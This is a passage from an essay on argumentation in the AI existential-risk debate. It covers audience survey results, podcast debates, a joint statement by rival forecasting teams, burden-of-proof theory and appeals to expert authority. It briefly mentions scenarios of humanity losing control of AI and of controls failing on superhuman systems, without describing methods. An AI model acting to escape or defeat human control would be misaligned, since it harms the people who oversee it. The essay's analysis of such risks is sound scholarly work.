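*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives a more detailed picture of how an audience responds, based on a survey of people who attended a book talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues, including that language models may be easier to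 align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

In surveys before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

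The median answer rose only one step on the scale, from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time, and 6 gave a lower one. The table breaks down the changes by how much people said they already knew about the subject. It leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.

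| Prior familiarity | People | Higher (%) | Same (%) | Lower (%) | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 40 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39 | 52 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 75 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 80 | 20 | −4 |

Before the event, familiarity did not correlate significantly with people's estimates, so lower starting estimates do not explain why newcomers moved more. Afterward, less familiar people tended to give higher estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but only two experts changed their answers, too few to support any explanation. A simpler explanation that fits the whole table is that people who already knew more heard less that was new to them.

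The study has no comparison group and no later survey, so it can't show whether the changes lasted. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. The audience was also unusual, since 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People also rated their prior familiarity only after the event, which may have affected their ratings.

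Even if the effect is real, it shows only that listeners moved toward the speaker's view. Kestin raised objections, but nobody argued the skeptical case, and a good skeptical speaker might have moved the same newcomers the other way. People also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 points among those who had known only a little. That is a large increase after about an hour with one advocate.

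### Why the speakers rarely move

The Harvard results suggest one reason a debate can change the audience's minds but not the speakers'. Audience members may be hearing an argument for the first time, while the speakers have probably already prepared a reply to it.

Speakers also have more to lose by changing their minds in public. If LeCun had told the Toronto audience that Bengio was right about something important, he would have helped resolve their disagreement but probably lost votes. This makes it hard to tell what speakers believe. Castro (2021), in *Argumentation and Persistent Disagreement*, distinguishes people's beliefs from their commitments, the positions they publicly defend. Just as a lawyer can defend a client they believe is guilty, a debater can keep defending a position in public after starting to doubt it.

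Experts do change their minds, though not necessarily because of an opponent's speech on stage. Bengio told the Toronto audience that he used to think superintelligence was a long way off, but changed his mind because of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The trading firm Jane Street held a debate in 2011 between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on whether AI would lead to an intelligence explosion. In September 2026 the firm was advertising a new panel on the same question, with Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil among the speakers, according to a sponsor's note in Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*. The first debate did not settle the question, but holding another makes sense if the purpose is to inform an audience, because both the evidence and the audience have changed in fifteen years.

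### Interviews and online comments

An interview is a kind of information-seeking dialogue, in which the host tries to bring out what the guest knows or thinks. Guests often have another aim. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance that, if AI development doesn't slow down, there could be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the episode as a chance for Christiano to explain a perspective and "deliver an urgent message". Christiano was also trying to persuade the listeners. A long interview like this is a good way to learn what someone believes and why, but it is less useful for judging whether they are right, because nobody has the job of defending the opposite view.

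An episode's title can be a poor guide to its purpose. Patel called a September 2026 episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, but he brought the three guests together to hear in detail what was happening at the frontier of AI research.

Interviews at least give people time to develop an argument. Castro notes that broadcast time limits can prevent this, and that social media tends to spread emotional content more than rational. Many hostile replies online are also meant for bystanders. Mockery is unlikely to persuade its target, but it can show others which opinions will lose them respect.

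An exchange from November 2026 shows what happens when the parties have different aims. Patel had published an essay predicting superintelligence by 2030. A reader called Jim asked in the comments whether Patel had "a real job" that involved using AI every day. Jim guessed not, because Jim had such a job and saw nothing like what Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel called the comment a "gotcha", joked that it was debatable whether podcasting is a real job, and confirmed using AI every day. Patel also said that he had argued for a year and a half that the models' weak learning abilities limit their productivity.

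In his essay, Patel tried to persuade people about the future. In a comment, Jim challenged Patel's right to an opinion and reported how AI performs at work today. Patel largely accepted this evidence. They disagreed about whether today's weaknesses will last until 2030, and neither the insult nor the joke helped settle that. To make progress, Patel could have asked which tasks the AI failed at, and Jim could have said what improvement by next year would be surprising. But Patel was answering for the podcast's audience, and Jim wasn't there to reply.

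### The November 2026 debate

Patel's conversation with Erdil and Kokotajlo that same month had "debate" in its title, but it had no motion or vote. Patel opened by saying "I wouldn't call this exactly a debate" and said he hoped for a discussion.

The format made it easier to correct misunderstandings. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo replied that this was wrong, and that the claim was that people will probably lose control of AI in a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. This correction might have looked like a retreat in front of a voting audience.

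Erdil had spoken first and named the main source of their disagreement, the idea of a "software-only singularity". This is an intelligence explosion that happens with a fixed supply of chips and data and could, for example, bring ten years of progress in six months. Erdil did not think the evidence was strong enough to consider this likely within three years.

Much of the conversation then moved from persuasion to deliberation, as its full title, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, suggests. The two agreed that society needs a workable plan whichever of them is right, and that antagonizing China is a mistake if a global treaty will be necessary. The shift was legitimate because nobody presented agreement about a plan as an answer to the question about probability.

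Deliberation also revealed other disagreements. Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development. The two disagreed about how well very powerful AI systems would treat people, and about how far the apparent niceness of current systems is evidence of this. Their views on what to do therefore depended partly on factual questions they had not resolved.

### Should the two sides stop trying to persuade each other?

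Castro calls a disagreement persistent if the parties are unlikely to resolve it by persuasion even after they have shared their arguments. He proposes that they can then move to a different kind of dialogue:

- **Deliberation.** They put their positions on hold and look for new options. Two builders who disagree about whether to take on a large job might accept it only if the client offers a million dollars and allows three more months.
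- **Negotiation.** They split the difference. If one political party wants 18 percent renewable energy and the other wants 14, they can agree on 16.
- **Settlement.** They let a vote, an arbitrator or a coin decide.

Castro describes negotiation and settlement as giving up truth to reach agreement. After the compromise on energy, both parties are committed to 16 percent, but each still believes its own figure was right.

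David Godden and John Casey object that people who replace arguments with offers have abandoned what they set out to do. If a couple wants to find the best restaurant in town, they won't learn which one it is by taking turns to choose. Castro replies that people can change their goals. The couple may decide, after a long argument, that having dinner together matters more.

This reply works for dinner and energy policy, because people have to do something about both, but it doesn't work for beliefs, as Castro acknowledges, since nobody can change another person's mind by offering them something. A skeptic who gives AI catastrophe a probability of 0.1 percent can't honestly move to 5 percent in exchange for a concession. If both sides announced a compromise figure, it would be a mistake to cite it as expert opinion about the risk, because neither side would believe it.

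Negotiation also requires the parties to have something to trade. Governments and AI companies do, but most people who argue about AGI in public control neither laws nor data centers. Deliberation suits them better, since anyone can propose a policy and examine its consequences. But giving up on persuasion completely would be a mistake, because Castro's definition requires guessing whether arguments will keep failing, which is risky when new evidence about AI arrives every month.

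### Common ground between two rival forecasts

Two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, describes AI that automates AI research and then quickly transforms the world. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet. That June, Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated on the podcast Bankless, which advertised the episode, *AI DEBATE* (2025), as a clash between "two visions for the future of AI".

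In July, members of both teams attended a two-day workshop and looked for strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who was also there, wrote a first draft of what they agreed on, and the others revised it until it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

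The statement lists eleven points of agreement. It avoids one verbal dispute by defining "strong AGI" as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both teams accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that its arrival within the next decade would not be normal at all. The table shows some of the other points and what remained in dispute.

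| Subject | What both teams accepted | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | AI could beat the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much this shows about automating real jobs |
| Arrival of strong AGI | Probably not before 2029 | Whether it is likely within about ten years |
| Effects on society | At least as large as the internet's | Whether far greater changes will soon follow |
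| Alignment, or training AI to act on human values | Unsolved, and unsafe as the only line of defense | Whether other controls will work on superhuman AI |
| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether a lack of real-world data and other obstacles would slow it down |

They also agreed that nobody should give today's AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They agreed that AI developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should evaluate the developers' models, and governments should protect whistleblowers and hire more technical experts.

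Neither team gave up anything it believed, so this was not a compromise in Castro's sense, and it did not resolve their main disagreement. On Kokotajlo's side, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls that disagreement "paradigmatic", and a guide from AI as Normal Technology has a section on why a "middle ground" is hard to find.

Some of the agreement also depended on the dates the teams chose. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, so they agreed "only barely" that it would probably not arrive before 2029. If the statement had used 2035 instead, the teams would have been far apart. A year later, Kokotajlo told Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with the shared forecast.

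The teams may also have been wrong where they agreed. Both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI's mathematical results in autumn 2026 already make that forecast look too cautious, at least if mathematics counts as science.

The policy points have held up better because they don't depend on a date. A government considering whether to require independent audits would benefit from knowing that people who disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe support them. This agreement is progress on the practical question, even though nobody has changed their mind about superintelligence.

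There has been less progress on measures that require larger sacrifices. The statement doesn't address whether companies should pause AI development, a question that divided Erdil and Kokotajlo. A pause could mean giving up large benefits, so the case for it depends much more on how likely and how close the danger is. The teams said they were still working together on measurements that would show early which of their two futures was approaching.

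## The burden of proof

Arguments about AI often stall because each side thinks the other bears the burden of proof. Skeptics say that anyone who predicts the end of humanity must prove it, while concerned people say that companies building such powerful machines must prove the machines are safe. Neither proof is available at present, so whichever side has to supply one will lose, and much of the argument is about who bears the burden.

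### Burdens, presumptions and standards

*Burden of Proof* (Walton, 1988) defines the burden of proof as an allocation that sets how strong an argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. Whoever has the burden must give reasons for a claim and withdraw it if those reasons are too weak. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) explains that a presumption is a claim that stands until someone gives good enough reason to reject it, so it puts the burden on the people who deny it. For example, courts may presume that someone missing for more than seven years is dead, but they drop the presumption if the person turns up. The standard of proof is the amount of support a claim needs to succeed.

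In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden of proof and must establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The defense can win just by exposing weaknesses in the prosecution's case. This rule lets some guilty people go free so that fewer innocent people are convicted. In a civil trial, the usual standard is the preponderance of the evidence, so the side with the weightier evidence wins, even if the difference is small. Walton describes a customer who sued a dry cleaner over a lost dress. She had no receipt and there was no record of it in the cleaner's books, so the judge ruled for the cleaner.

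The judge could do that without being sure the customer was wrong. People can use a burden of proof to decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, but not to find out what is true. In another of Walton's examples, a man picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He should handle it as if it were, but doing so gives him no evidence that it is.

### Why a public debate can't assign the burden

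Before a trial begins, both sides know from the rules of evidence who must prove what and when that burden shifts. In Walton's account, for example, a defendant who pleads insanity has to prove it.

Public debate has no such rules. Godden and Walton quote the logician Alfred Sidgwick, who pointed out in 1884 that nobody outside special institutions has the authority to make them. Nobody is penalized for putting the burden on the wrong side. Telling an opponent to prove something is therefore only a request, which the opponent can refuse. Andreessen can keep describing existential risk as speculation, and no judge will rule that he or Yudkowsky has lost by default.

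Appeals to tradition can't settle who bears the burden of proof, because traditional presumptions conflict. Richard Whately, the nineteenth-century archbishop whose work is the usual starting point for theories of presumption, thought there was a presumption against every change. But he also thought that restrictions are bad in themselves, so anyone who defends one must show that it is necessary. Building AGI would be an enormous change, so the first presumption puts the burden on the companies, while the second puts it on legislators who want to restrict them by banning it. Whately left it to common sense to decide which presumption is stronger.

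Walton (2010), in *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs*, uses a debate in Rhode Island about no-fault car insurance to show how such an argument can go wrong. In Walton's invented dialogue, one side demands proof that the new system would lower rates, and the other demands proof that it wouldn't. Soon they are contradicting each other about who has to provide the proof, and neither has offered any evidence about rates.

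Organizers can solve the problem for one evening by counting votes before and after the debate, as the Munk Debate did. This gives both sides the same task of winning people over, even if most of the audience favors one side at the start, but the rule only determines who wins the debate.

### The case for demanding extraordinary evidence

The skeptical presumption is that AI will not cause a catastrophe unless someone shows otherwise. The argument for it goes like this:

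1. A forecast of something unlike anything in the past starts with a low probability.
2. The lower that probability, the stronger the evidence it takes to make the forecast credible.
3. AI has never caused a global catastrophe, and societies have usually absorbed new technologies gradually.
4. People who predict such a catastrophe must therefore supply very strong evidence, and until they do, everyone else can assume it won't happen.

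Bayes' rule supports the second premise. The strength of evidence needed depends heavily on the starting probability. Raising a probability from 0.1 percent to 50 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999, while starting from 8 percent takes a ratio of 11.5. In Koçak and colleagues' analysis of Andreessen's argument, Andreessen explicitly says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, but the language models had to supply the premise that claims about AI destroying humanity *are* extraordinary.

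The argument is most vulnerable at that unstated premise, because whether a claim looks extraordinary depends on what it is compared with. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, written in 2021 while he was helping to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky examined several comparisons for the forecast that AI would bring about a qualitatively different world this century. One comparison makes the forecast look absurd: if humanity has as many centuries ahead of it as behind it, the chance that any particular century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

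Other comparisons make it look much less strange. One Open Philanthropy study estimated the chance of AGI using only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in and the fact that they had not succeeded. The field began in 1956, so its failure so far is weaker evidence of difficulty than thousands of years of failure would be, and the next few decades could contain a large share of all the work ever done on it. The study's best guess was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Economic history is similarly ambiguous. Growth has been steady for two centuries but has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, and another study found that continuing the longer trend would produce explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

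A skeptic can reply that these figures concern the arrival of powerful AI and are little evidence of whether it would kill anyone. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to yield a probability. This is a strong objection to confident forecasts of doom, but if they are right, the gradual arrival of electricity can't show that the risk is low either, and the skeptical presumption loses its third premise.

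Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument that doesn't need that premise. They think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. People who want to restrict AI because of a high risk estimate therefore have to justify the estimate. This argument gives legislators a reason to hesitate without showing that AI is safe.

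### The case for making developers prove safety

The precautionary presumption is that AI may be dangerous until its developers show otherwise. The argument for it also has four steps:

1. People who expose others to a serious danger owe them evidence that the risk is acceptably low.
2. AI developers may be exposing everyone to a catastrophe.
3. They know their systems better than outsiders do and decide when to release them.
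4. They must therefore show that a system is safe enough, and should not release it until they have.

Yampolskiy takes this position in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which requires developers to show that a system is safe both at release and for as long as it operates. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that mature high-risk industries already put the burden on the developer or manufacturer. Drug imports show why this matters. After contaminated heparin, an imported blood thinner, killed patients, a member of a committee looking into the problem complained that US regulators had to show at the border that a shipment was unsafe. He wanted the importer to show that it was safe, which would stop untested shipments from getting through.

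The main objection is that nobody can prove a new technology completely safe, so the rule would block everything. Blocking a technology can also be dangerous. Critics of precaution cite a cholera outbreak that followed from fear of chlorinated water, and reluctance to fortify food with folic acid, which reduces birth defects. Yampolskiy concedes that complete proof is unlikely and treats this as a reason for precaution.

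Some people also think the evidence has to come from use. The Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* attributes this view to the economist Tyler Cowen and to Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. They doubt anyone can predict how AI will develop, and want society to learn what it does from experience and deal with specific harms as they appear.

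Defenders of the precautionary presumption can answer that "safe" need not mean "certainly safe". *Affirmative safety* proposes that developers keep risks below an acceptable level. Under Walton's more flexible proposal, a critic must first produce at least a little evidence of serious, irreversible harm. The developer must then provide evidence of safety, and how much depends on the severity and likelihood of the harm and on the technology's benefits. Learning from use works when people can recover from their mistakes, as with a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it would not work for a system that humanity permanently lost control of.

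Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, try to shift the burden in another way, by asking skeptics how humanity will survive instead of asking how AI could destroy it. They offer four possibilities: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough, humanity bans it, AI's goals make it harmless, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity dies only if all four fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6 percent. For a risk of 0.1 percent, a skeptic would have to put each chance of failure at about 18 percent.

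Giving a survival story is a useful exercise for a skeptic who has only criticized other people's scenarios. But a concerned person who says that all four protections will fail is also making four claims. Asking the skeptic for a survival story changes who has to explain the numbers, but it doesn't change the arithmetic or give a reason to choose 50 percent over 18 percent.

The two presumptions conflict less than they seem to, because the skeptical one is mainly about what to believe and the precautionary one is about what to do. Someone can think a catastrophe very unlikely and still want to see the safety tests, as airline passengers do.

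### Big bang, low bar

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends the precautionary side with a principle from risk management: the worse a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. This is because one kind of mistake can do more harm than the other. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing an existential risk would be far worse than wrongly worrying about it, so Price thinks people who want to set the risk aside need a much stronger case than people who want to investigate it.

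Price mainly criticizes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price argues that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be so sure when leading AI scientists disagreed.

To suggest how low the acceptable risk from AI should be, Price starts with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. A threat to eight billion people should have to meet a stricter limit, so Price proposes commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit for AI. Skeptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's project put the risk at 0.1 percent, which is 10,000 times higher.

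This comparison is very rough. A flight takes a few hours, while the forecasters were estimating the risk up to 2100. Airlines can also measure their risk over millions of flights. No developer could demonstrate a risk of 1 in 10 million for a new kind of machine, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be larger than that. Price's figure is better as a reason to investigate than as a test that AI has to pass.

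If tiny probabilities of vast harm matter this much, they might seem to justify anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens, without any evidence, to torture trillions of people by magic if you refuse. However unlikely you think the threat is, the stranger can name enough victims to make paying look like the better bet.

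Price replies that any practical use of the principle must rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good answer to someone who accepts a figure like 0.1 percent. But a mugger can also claim a high probability, and the reply won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the figures have no sound basis.

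People can take a risk seriously without accepting every precaution against it. They usually give up little by investigating a risk, but they would give up much more by stopping AI development. Even a very large threat isn't evidence that a particular precaution would help. Anyone who would restrict AI because of a small chance that it kills everyone should also count a small chance that the restriction makes extinction more likely as a reason not to. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. People therefore need evidence about the precaution as well as the danger.

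### When the disagreement affects what to do

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss *L* and has probability *p*, so the expected loss is *pL*. A precaution costs *C* and removes a share *r* of that expected loss. It is worth taking if *rpL* is greater than *C*, or in other words if

*p* > *C*/(*rL*)

Suppose the precaution costs 1 unit, say a billion dollars, and removes a tenth of the expected loss from a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of the catastrophe is above 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1 percent. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the median skeptic put the risk at 0.12 percent and the median concerned participant at 20 percent. The skeptic would expect the precaution to save 0.12 units and should reject it, while the concerned participant would expect it to save 20 units and should accept it.

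If the catastrophe would instead cause a loss of 100,000 units, the threshold drops to 0.01 percent, and both should take the precaution even though they still disagree about the risk. The table shows how the answer changes with the other numbers.

| Case | *C* | *r* | *L* | Threshold (%) | Worth it at 0.12%? | Worth it at 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 | No | Yes |
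| Greater loss | 1 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Greater loss, costlier precaution | 100 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Greater loss, less effective precaution | 1 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Original loss, very costly precaution | 30 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 30 | No | No |

When the stakes are higher, the two people still disagree, but about more expensive precautions. If the possible loss is 1,000 units, they disagree about precautions that cost between 0.12 and 20 units. If it is 100,000, they disagree about those that cost between 12 and 2,000. When the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams looked for common ground, they endorsed independent audits but didn't address a pause, which fits this pattern.

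The other numbers can also be disputed. Some people include everyone who might ever have lived in *L*, the loss from extinction. As *L* grows without limit, the threshold falls toward zero and the formula justifies every precaution that helps even slightly, which is Pascal's mugging again. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would backfire, *r* is negative and no probability could justify them. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting a year for evidence, which may be better if the danger isn't close.

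### Is one probability enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can supply a useful *p*. They say a forecaster can justify a probability with past frequencies, a reliable theory or personal judgment. Scientists have the first two for asteroid impacts, because they can count small impacts and use physics to estimate how often large ones happen. Forecasters have neither for AI, so they can only use judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

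A forecaster's record doesn't help much in judging very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this person was worse than someone without the habit. So we can't tell from a good record whether a forecaster's 1 percent should really be one in a million, and that difference could decide whether a precaution is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible.

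In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) raises a different objection. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe, and Lohn thinks a single figure hides the difference between randomness and ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, based on the sides you have seen. But in Lohn's technical sense, your "belief" in a star is 1/6, because you know of a star on only one side, and its "plausibility" is 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank. The gap between the two figures comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

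Lohn applies this to AI by dividing an expert's view into three shares that add up to 100 percent: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first share, and plausibility is belief plus ignorance. To get a probability, Lohn ignores the ignorance and divides belief by the sum of the two certainties. The table shows one way a skeptical and a concerned person could hold the same belief in catastrophe and still give probabilities 250 times apart.

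| | Certain it will happen (%) | Certain it won't (%) | Ignorance (%) | Plausibility (%) | Probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 0.05 | 49.95 | 50 | 50.05 | 0.1 |
| Concerned | 0.05 | 0.15 | 99.8 | 99.85 | 25 |

These two people agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim that this describes the real groups, whose arguments suggest that their beliefs differed too. Nobody asked the groups how strong they thought the evidence was on each side, so Lohn wants policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

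Those questions take little effort to ask and are worth asking, but the mathematics has its own problems. Suppose two independent experts put 15 and 20 percent on a catastrophe and the rest on there being none. One standard rule for combining their views gives a plausibility of about 4 percent, and another gives 32 percent. If the experts instead assign the rest to ignorance, the plausibility is 100 percent. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming, and that experts have had more practice at estimating probabilities.

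Someone still has to decide whether to take the precaution. If the threshold for acting is 1 percent, both people in the table have a belief far below it and a plausibility far above it. A government that acts only when belief passes the threshold adopts the skeptical presumption, because it waits for evidence of danger. One that acts whenever plausibility passes the threshold adopts the precautionary presumption, because only evidence of safety can lower plausibility. Separating out ignorance makes it clearer what the two sides disagree about, but they still need to agree on which presumption should apply when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

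### Agreeing on a standard first

Walton's 1988 paper says that the best time to set the burden of proof is at the start of a discussion. The 2010 paper makes an exception for deliberation. There is nothing to prove until someone makes a proposal, and Walton thinks neither side should start with a heavier burden, even when public safety is at stake. Parties can follow both pieces of advice if they agree at the start on how much evidence a proposal will need, given its stakes, and leave open who will propose what.

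For example, a company and its critics could settle four things before they discuss a new model:

- **The proposal.** "Release this model to the public in March" is something they can decide. "AI is safe" is too vague.
- **The default.** They say what happens if the evidence is inconclusive, such as a release to a few hundred testers.
- **The threshold.** They estimate the cost of delay, the loss from a catastrophe and how much of the risk a delay would remove before anyone states a probability. This makes it harder to choose those numbers to suit a conclusion.
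- **The evidence.** *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts arguments for a system's safety into four groups, which can serve as a checklist: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted to behave, or credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Each side should also say what evidence would satisfy it. A skeptic who demands extraordinary evidence of danger should be able to describe evidence that could appear before a disaster. A concerned person who demands evidence of safety should be able to name test results that would make a release acceptable. If no possible result would make it acceptable, that person wants a ban and should argue for one openly.

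Agreeing on a standard of proof will be hard when both sides can already see whom it favors. It is easier before the test results come in, or when the same rule will apply to many future models and nobody knows how each will perform. A government can then make the standard a condition of a license, and companies can write it into a contract. Two podcast guests can't enforce a standard, but they can each state theirs at the start, so listeners will notice if either guest changes it halfway through.

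## Appeals to expert authority

Most people who follow the argument about AGI have never trained a large model or studied how to control one, so they can't check the evidence themselves and rely on someone who has. Logic textbooks have often listed the appeal to authority as a fallacy, and John Locke urged people to judge the truth of claims for themselves. The philosopher Mark Battersby thinks Locke's advice was good when priests claimed authority over knowledge, but that nobody could follow it today. You accept even your own date of birth because you trust your parents or a certificate.

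Deferring to someone is reasonable when you have evidence that they are much more likely than you to be right about the question. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) gives the example of a passerby who tells you a sophisticated mathematical claim that you understand but have never considered. You have good reason to believe the claim if you recognize the speaker as a mathematics professor, but not if the speaker is nine years old.

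Some philosophers doubt that expertise is worth this much. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites studies in which experts judging under uncertainty did not do significantly better than novices or even chance, and others in which they had much the same biases as novices. These findings can't hold in every field, since mechanics repair cars that their owners can't. But a mechanic soon finds out whether a repair worked, while someone who predicts the effects of AGI may wait decades to learn whether the prediction was right.

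### Walton's questions and the extinction statement

Walton treats an expert's opinion as creating a presumption. If an expert in a field says that a claim in that field is true, listeners can accept it provisionally, until someone raises a doubt that nobody can answer. In *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997), he lists six questions they should ask:

1. How credible is this person as an expert?
2. Does the claim belong to the field in which the person is an expert?
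3. What exactly did the person say, and does it imply the claim?
4. Is the person honest and reliable?
5. Do other experts agree?
6. What evidence supports the person's opinion?

These questions help in judging the best-known appeal to authority in the AI debate. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI and who had left Google that month. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on par with the risk of nuclear war", and proposed steps toward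 governing it globally.

Guterres cited credible experts but claimed more than the statement they had signed. It said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority, but it did not estimate that risk or equate it with the risk of nuclear war. Someone who put the probability of extinction at 1 percent could have signed it, by the same reasoning that Price uses to defend a low bar for taking risks seriously. Fisher and Severini object that experts were deeply divided, yet Guterres presented the signers' view as one they all shared. The statement also gave no evidence, so anyone who asked Walton's last question had to look elsewhere. It is good support for the claim that many leading AI scientists take extinction seriously, but not for the claim that extinction is likely.

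Hinton has since won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which makes his signature more famous but is little evidence of his skill as a forecaster. The companies whose heads signed have kept building more capable systems. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down, while an outside assessment found that his company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. A critic could take the signers' conduct as a sign that they never believed the warning, but they could also have believed it and expected a competitor to go ahead if they stopped.

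### Choosing between experts who disagree

Walton's fifth question causes the most trouble for a layperson, because the experts do disagree. Hinton and Bengio think AI could cause a catastrophe, and Yann LeCun thinks people greatly overstate the danger. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use to choose between rival experts without becoming one:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how they answer the other's
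- agreement from other experts
- other people's assessments of their expertise, including credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

#### Arguments

A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, which Goldman thinks is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. He warns that quick, polished answers are poor evidence of expertise, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them too.

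In the AGI dispute, both sides have answered each other for years, so neither has an obvious advantage of this kind. A layperson who hears only one side can easily get the wrong impression. At the Harvard book talk, where nobody argued the skeptical case, people who knew only a little about the subject moved furthest toward the speaker's view.

#### Agreement from other experts

More experts on one side should count for more, but only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show why. Suppose two experts, *X* and *Y*, both believe a claim *H*. Their agreement multiplies the odds of *H* by

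P(*X* believes *H* | *H*) / P(*X* believes *H* | not *H*) × P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* does, and *H*) / P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* does, and not *H*)

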